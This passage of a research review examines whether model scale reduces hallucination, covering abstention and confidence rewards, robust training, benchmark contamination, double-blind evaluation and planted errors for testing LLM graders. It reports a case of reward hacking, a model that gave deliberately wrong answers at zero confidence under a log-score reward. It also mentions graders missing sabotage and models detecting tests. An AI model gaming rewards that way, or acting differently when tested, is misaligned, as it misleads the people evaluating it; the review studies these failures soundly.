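| Qwen3, 235 billion | 58.2% | 47.4% | 19% | 39% |

A model can only lose answers it would otherwise have got right, so a more accurate model can lose more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the relative loss hardly changed with size, so the drop in points is a poor measure of vulnerability. In the other two families, the relative loss also rose with size. In every family, the larger model was still more accurate than the smaller one when given false context, and it corrected the false statement more often. *PHRBench* calls this pattern a "strong-model trap". The term is a fair warning against assuming that capable models will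 notice bad input, but the pattern is not a reason to prefer a small model.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

Retrieval gives a model more facts, while abstention training teaches it to decline to answer when it lacks the facts it needs. In much of the reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning, the reward, like an accuracy score, counts only correct answers, so a model earns no more by abstaining than by answering wrongly.

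*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead used three rewards: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average reward is therefore the net score. During training, the model responds to each question several times. Responses that score above the average for that question become more likely, and those below it less likely. If two responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the usual reward scores all four the same, and the model learns nothing from them. With three rewards, the average is −0.5, so the abstentions become more likely. If three responses are right and one is an abstention, the average is 0.75, so the abstention becomes less likely. The model thus learns to abstain mainly on the questions it tends to get wrong.

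The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The hallucination rate has the same definition as in AA-Omniscience, not HalluHard:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without retrieval* | | | | |
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 78% | −20.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 100% | −26.7 |
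| Three rewards | 31.0% | 20.5% | 30% | +10.5 |
| *With retrieval* | | | | |
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 87% | −16.4 |
| Reward for right answers only | 52.2% | 47.7% | almost 100% | +4.5 |
| Three rewards | 44.4% | 18.8% | 34% | +25.6 |

With retrieval, the model trained on three rewards gave 29 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the one rewarded only for right answers, but also about 8 fewer right ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with the untrained model, it gave almost 7 more right answers per 100 questions with retrieval and only slightly fewer without it, so how many right answers are lost to abstention depends on what the developer would otherwise have done.

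A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 50% for r = 0, 75% for r = 0.5 and 25% for r = −0.5. On one of the four sets, raising r from 0 to 0.5 cut wrong answers from 19% to 16% but also cut right answers from 57% to 51%. Lowering r to −0.5 instead increased accuracy by only about one point and raised wrong answers to 27%.

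Combining retrieval with abstention training raised the net score more than either did alone. For Llama, retrieval alone added 4.5 points, training with the three rewards alone added 31, and both together added 47, more than the sum of the separate gains. For Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, retrieval alone added 31 points, the rewards alone 44, and both together 62, less than the sum of 75. A plausible reason for Llama's result is that training taught it to use the retrieved documents better, since retrieval without training did not reduce its wrong answers.

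Released models also show that guessing can change without much change in knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 50% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at similar accuracy. If both answered 54% of questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40% to 23% of all questions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models may differ in more than how Google trained them to abstain. But a gain in knowledge would have raised accuracy, so it can't explain most of the drop.

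### Rewarding a model for stating its confidence

An abstention throws away the answer, even if it had a 40% chance of being right. A model can instead give its answer with a confidence level and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1. The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather and other forecasts. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

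p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, where it equals p². A model that is right 30% of the time averages a reward of 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3, but −0.27 if it states 0.9. Because p² rises with p, giving the answer most likely to be right also maximizes the expected reward.

That second property does not hold for every scoring rule. If the penalty is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an uncertain model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a toy guessing task, a model trained with this rule did that and got every answer wrong. On real questions, the rule caused no such collapse but did slightly worse than the Brier score.

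Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | Ordinary reward | Reward with confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar task | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, familiar task | 37 points | 3 points |
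| Accuracy, six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other question sets | 46 points | 21 points |

The method barely reduced accuracy, but a gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. On these questions, stated confidence predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 (chance level) after ordinary training. A program can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers, which needs no training but doubles the compute per question.

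Writing out an analysis of its uncertainty made the model's responses on the familiar task 2.7 times as long, at 249 tokens instead of 92. Most of the benefit remained when the model skipped the analysis and just stated a number, which took 113 tokens and gave a calibration error of 9 points. Damani and colleagues trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models gain as much.

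### Training for a shift in the data

Abstaining is little help to an image classifier that is sure that a cow on a beach is a seal. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a model can achieve a low average by relying on the background if most cows stand on grass. Group-robust training minimises the error of the worst group instead:

minimise the largest of (L₁, L₂, … L_k)

Here L₁ to L_k are the average losses on k groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. After each step, the algorithm gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. Suppose 95% of the photographs have a typical background. A model with an error rate of 2% on these and 40% on the rest averages 3.9%, while a model with rates of 5% and 10% averages 5.25%. Ordinary training favors the first model because its average is lower, but group-robust training favors the second because its error rate on the worst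 group is 10% rather than 40%.

This method can be useless on a large network, which can fit every training photograph, including the rare ones, and so leave no loss to reduce in any group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues described this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They found that the method works on such networks if the developer also limits how closely they fit the training data, for example by stopping training early. Accuracy on the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points. The developer also has to identify the groups in advance, so the method can't protect against a background that nobody thought to label.

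Averaging weights does not need groups. Fine-tuning a general model such as CLIP on one dataset makes it better at that dataset but can erase some of its ability to handle other kinds of image. The remedy is to mix the two versions, weight by weight:

mixed weight = (1 − α) × weight before fine-tuning + α × weight after

With α = 0.5, each weight is halfway between its old and new values. This works because fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, so the models in between still work. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights would normally produce a useless network. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues improved accuracy over earlier methods by 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and by 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. The mixing takes almost no extra compute, but it needs a good general model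 to start from, so it preserves the benefits of broad pretraining rather than replacing them.

Many other specialised methods have done worse under fair conditions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared a range of them, including group-robust training, with ordinary training on seven image collections. Each method had to work on a kind of image missing from its training data. When every method used the same network and received equal tuning effort, none beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. Earlier papers had often compared a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned standard one. Another problem was choosing settings by their results on the test images, which a developer facing a new kind of image could not do.

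Later work qualified this conclusion without overturning it. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averaged the weights from many points in a single training run and beat the best earlier results on five of these collections by an average of 1.6 points, a real but small gain. The original conclusion also does not contradict the large gains from group-robust training, which is tested on rare groups that are present and labelled in the training data, while these collections test on kinds of image that are missing from it altogether.

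### Collecting the rare cases

If training data lacks a rare kind of input, a developer can collect examples of it, which can help more than scale. Adding other kinds of misbehaviour to the training data helped Feng and colleagues' classifier much more than tripling its size did, and CLIP's robustness came from the variety of its training images.

Finding rare cases takes a lot of work. Suppose a developer wants 10,000 pictures of something that appears in one image in 100,000. People would have to look through a billion images. If an existing model can pick out 80% of the relevant images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, people have to check only about a million, and they will find 8,000. The model will miss the other 2,000, which are probably the most useful examples for training it. A large collection built this way can therefore still leave out the hardest examples in the rare category.

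Collecting targeted data and scaling can support each other, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models needed fewer drawings to learn that style when they had trained on more photographs. But collecting works one category at a time, as with a register of birthdays, and helps little with arbitrary facts that nobody has listed, such as who taught at a village school.

### Whether a fix carries over

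A targeted method is much more valuable if it also reduces failures its designers did not have in mind. There is modest evidence that the three-reward training of Wei and colleagues does this. They trained their models only on factual questions, yet Llama's wrong answers on school mathematics fell from 16% to 13%, and its accuracy rose from 83% to 85%.

An older method failed the same test badly. It samples 256 answers to each training question, changes the question's label to "I don't know" if all of them are wrong, and trains the model to copy the labels. On factual questions, it reduced errors, but less than the three rewards did. On school mathematics, the model abstained from 91% of problems and answered only 2% correctly, compared with 83% for the original model. Wrong answers fell from 16% to 6%, so a test that counted only those would have shown an improvement.

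Damani and colleagues trained one version of their model on mathematics after showing it 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. This version had the best calibration of all the versions, but its accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without the examples. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding one sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 50%.

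The choice of test can also make abstention look more general than it is. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and research papers that did not exist, and about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure ones, perhaps because faint traces of a real item in the training data make a guess more likely. A developer who tests abstention only with invented names could therefore miss much of the guessing about real people and papers.

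## Test designs that could decide the question

A comparison of large and small models can mislead if the test rewards guessing, as accuracy does.

### Scoring that does not reward guessing

When a test counts only correct answers, guessing raises the expected score even if the guess has a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular evaluations and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

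If a wrong answer instead costs L points, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L. The model should therefore answer only if p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 0 without a penalty, 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

Kalai and colleagues use the term "open rubric" for a scoring rule stated in the question. They tested one on two OpenAI models. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. When the question stated that only correct answers earned credit, both models answered almost everything, and GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%. The lead of o4-mini, the older model, on the ordinary questions had come from guessing. Guessing could also give one model a lead in a comparison of model sizes.

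Their main experiment tested whether open rubrics would change a developer's mind about a method that reduces hallucination. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models. With the method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains. Each cell shows the result without this check and then with it. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the published scores.

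| Model | Right, no rubric | Wrong, no rubric | Score, stated penalty of 0 | Score, stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two thirds of the other models', but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9).

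A penalty of 1 favoured the check even when the questions didn't mention the penalty, so stating the rubric doesn't explain all of these results. When the stated penalty was 0, the rubric included an instruction to always answer, so the models used the check to pick the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. This gained them only one or two points.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at the higher penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

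A study of scaling could use the same set of penalties. The score with a penalty of 0 mostly measures knowledge, while the scores at 3 and 9 also depend on how well a model identifies answers that are likely to be wrong. If a larger model scores higher than a smaller one at 0 but lower at 9, it has more knowledge but is worse at deciding when to answer. The study should also include ordinary questions because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a penalty. A model that follows a stated rubric well might still present guesses as fact in conversation.

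### Matched models and rare facts

To isolate the effect of size, a developer would train several sizes of one model family with the same data and post-training. Researchers would then group the test questions by how often each fact appears in the training data, because an overall average can hide how little the larger models improve on rare facts. Suppose 90% of questions concern common facts and 10% rare ones. If errors fall from 10% to 4% on the common facts but only from 60% to 58% on the rare ones, the overall error rate falls from 15% to 9.4%.

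*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of models that comes close to meeting these conditions. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi trained four of the six models on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. It also released the training data, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it. The error rate on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 19.3% for the model with 3.7 billion parameters and 11.9% for the one with 32 billion. This 38% drop is about the same as in the example above, and it doesn't show whether the larger model improved on rare facts.

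The release also includes checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. Researchers could compare an early and a late checkpoint of the same model to separate the effect of data from that of size. They could also compare the 32-billion-parameter model with a 36-billion-parameter one that uses only about a seventh as many parameters per token. If recognising an impossible request depends on the computation per token, as the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss models hinted, the 32-billion-parameter model should do better. The two models also differ in the design of their attention layers, so a gap between them might not be due to computation alone.

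The finished K2-Horizon models are less suitable because their post-training differs by size. For example, the 3.7-billion and 7-billion models received extra training to stop them from repeating themselves. Researchers would need to start from the checkpoints before post-training and treat every size alike. They would also need to count facts carefully, because other models generated about 10 trillion of the training tokens. A fact may therefore appear in many wordings, and the developers did not check most of this generated text for errors.

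Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, added a targeted method, retrieval, at each of several sizes. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and tested each with and without retrieved passages. They measured the improvement in the probability that the model gave to the right answer, using a logarithmic scale, and found that the gain from retrieval followed

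gain ∝ N^(−δ) × (D/N)^(−ζ)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If δ and ζ were both zero, retrieval would help every model equally. On SimpleQA, δ was 0.81, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times the data, gained about 6.5 times less from retrieval.

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests gave the opposite result, with larger models gaining more. Both results can be true. If retrieval raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 10%, that is a tenfold improvement, but the model still chooses a wrong answer that has 50%. A larger model that goes from 35% to 50% may switch to the right answer from a wrong one at 40%. Accuracy matters more to a user who sees only the final answer.

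For models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving documents only from the model's own training data provided 72–92% of the gain from retrieving new documents. Much of the information these models lacked was therefore in their training data, but they had failed to store or recall it.

Researchers also need to define in advance what it means for gains to "add up". Suppose a larger model alone cuts an error rate from 40% to 20%, and retrieval alone does the same. If the two work independently, together they cut it to 10%. This 30-point gain is less than the 40 points their separate gains add up to, even though neither method interferes with the other.

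### Controls for contamination

Gains from leaked test questions can look like an effect of scale. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. Larger models benefited more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. These models were too small to solve such problems without having seen them, so the result doesn't show how much a stronger model would learn from a leak. The effect also shrank as models trained on more fresh text, and it shrank faster in a 93-million-parameter model than in the smallest one.

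Checking for leaks before post-training isn't enough. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), the advantage from five leaked copies of a test faded as pretraining continued, but some of it returned after fine-tuning. This is another reason to give models of every size the same post-training.

Keeping questions private is the most common protection against leaks, and comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal one. Artificial Analysis reports a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores on AA-Omniscience across 86 models, and *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, reports about 0.97 across 47 model configurations. Part of the agreement on AA-Omniscience comes from how Jackson and colleagues chose the original public questions, which they selected so that scores on them would match those on the full set. A high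 correlation also wouldn't reveal a leak that raised every model's public score by ten points, so the near-zero average difference between public and private scores is better evidence against such a leak.

Even a perfect match leaves another kind of contamination undetected. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates", problems with the same solution as a test question but different wording. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming test, and for every problem in MBPP, a simpler programming test. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

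They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose by about 20 points both on that half and on the other half, which the model had not trained on. When only 4 in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, roughly the natural rate, accuracy on the untouched half still rose by 10–11 points. Scores on a related test of detective puzzles stayed flat, but they started close to chance, so they were unlikely to show much improvement. If the untouched half of MuSR had been the private part of the test, public and private scores would have matched even though both were inflated.

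Some of these duplicates are hard to call contamination. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any programming course covers something similar. Users benefit if the model has learned it, but success on such a problem is no evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar ones. Larger datasets will also contain more duplicates, so a study that increases the amount of data also makes the test easier. Removing close matches from the training data, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did for images, would solve this problem, but it requires open data and a new training run.

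Questions dated after the end of training avoid word-for-word leaks. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting problems from new programming contests. But a new contest problem can still be equivalent to one in the training data that is worded differently, and unless the model can search, questions about recent events test whether it abstains rather than what it recalls.

### Double-blind evaluation

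When an evaluator sends a private question to a model on the developer's computers, the developer gains access to it. The developer may promise not to store the question, but the evaluator can't verify that. The developer could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, but companies rarely do. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a method that avoids revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the evaluator, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

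The method relies on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the main steps:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the fingerprint against the software they agreed to.
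3. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions.
4. Both approve the code, the enclave runs the test, and the agreed recipients get the results.

Two organisations used the method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, used safety prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, including the model GPT-2.

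The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect all of the code that ran the model and Google's own services verified the enclave's fingerprint. The pilot covered only one small model and no factual questions. For research on scaling, the main advantage is that evaluators could test each new and larger model on the same questions while keeping them secret. The method can't remove semantic duplicates of the questions that are already in the training data, and it doesn't prevent a model from detecting that it may be in a test.

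### Planted errors

Researchers can measure how many errors a grader misses by inserting some themselves. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, took correct records of AI agents working with patient data and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the originals and the copies separately. The measure was

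discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of correct originals flagged

Judges who saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct originals, so it is important to subtract false alarms from their detection rate. After that subtraction, their discrimination was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged. When judges saw the full record, discrimination averaged 0.75. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 copies in which a laboratory check had been skipped.

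Other studies also found that graders miss substantive errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), four judges identified at most about a third of 60 conceptual errors planted in engineering solutions. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), researchers planted seven different errors in copies of one project, including a false headline finding, but only fabricated data lowered the marks substantially.

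Graders often do worse on real errors than on planted ones, as did the detector of sabotaged programs that Wen and colleagues tried, because real errors tend to be less clear-cut. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about databases. Its model-based checks withheld 70–90% of planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same judge scored 0.939 on constructed errors in clinical notes and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a detection rate of 80% leaves 1% of all answers wrong and undetected, while a rate of 43.7% leaves 2.8%.

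Planted errors also can't show whether a larger model's own mistakes are harder to spot, since the researchers wrote them. For that, experts would have to check a random sample of the outputs that the ordinary grader accepted from each size of model:

undetected failures = share of outputs accepted × share of accepted outputs that are wrong

Suppose the grader accepts 80% of a small model's outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and 94% of a large model's outputs, of which 3% are wrong. Undetected failures then fall from 4% to 2.8% of all outputs. Planted errors would still be useful in such a study to check that the experts themselves don't miss much.

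### Results that would count for or against scale

The table assumes that all the models come from one family, with the same data mixture and post-training.

| Measurement | Supports scale | Counts against scale | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by how rare the fact is | Errors fall clearly in the rarest group | Errors fall only for common facts | Rare errors fall because the larger model abstains more, and its accuracy on them does not rise |
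| Errors on data that researchers have verified as new | Errors fall as models grow | The gains vanish when researchers remove similar training data | Errors fall, but more slowly than on the ordinary test |
| Errors among outputs that the grader accepted | Undetected failures fall as a share of all outputs | Worse detection cancels out the lower failure rate | The grader catches a smaller share of errors, but nobody has counted the ones it missed |
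| Scores at several stated penalties | The larger model wins at every penalty | The larger model wins only when guessing is free | The larger model wins at low penalties and loses at high ones |
| Size combined with a targeted method | The larger model still makes fewer errors once both have the method | Extra size adds nothing once both have the method | Different measures disagree, as they did for retrieval |

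A result can also partly match more than one row. If scale reduced errors in the rarest group but did not reduce undetected failures, it would have improved the model without making its accepted answers safer to rely on.

Researchers have run most of these tests separately, and usually on a small scale. Gottesman and colleagues grouped questions by how often the facts appeared in known training data, but used models of only up to 1 billion parameters. Gu and colleagues used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, but with invented biographies. Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed a whole style of image and increased the dataset to 57 million images. Feng and colleagues tested classifiers of several sizes on kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. Kalai and colleagues compared stated penalties across models from four companies, not across model sizes.

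The evidence is most limited on whether scaling reduces the wrong answers that people accept. Wen and colleagues counted these answers, but at only one model size. A follow-up could repeat their experiment on the matched K2-Horizon checkpoints, with the same post-training for each size and questions grouped by rarity. It would test how model size affects both the failure rate and the failures that go undetected. The largest of those checkpoints has 36 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for the much larger models that most people use.
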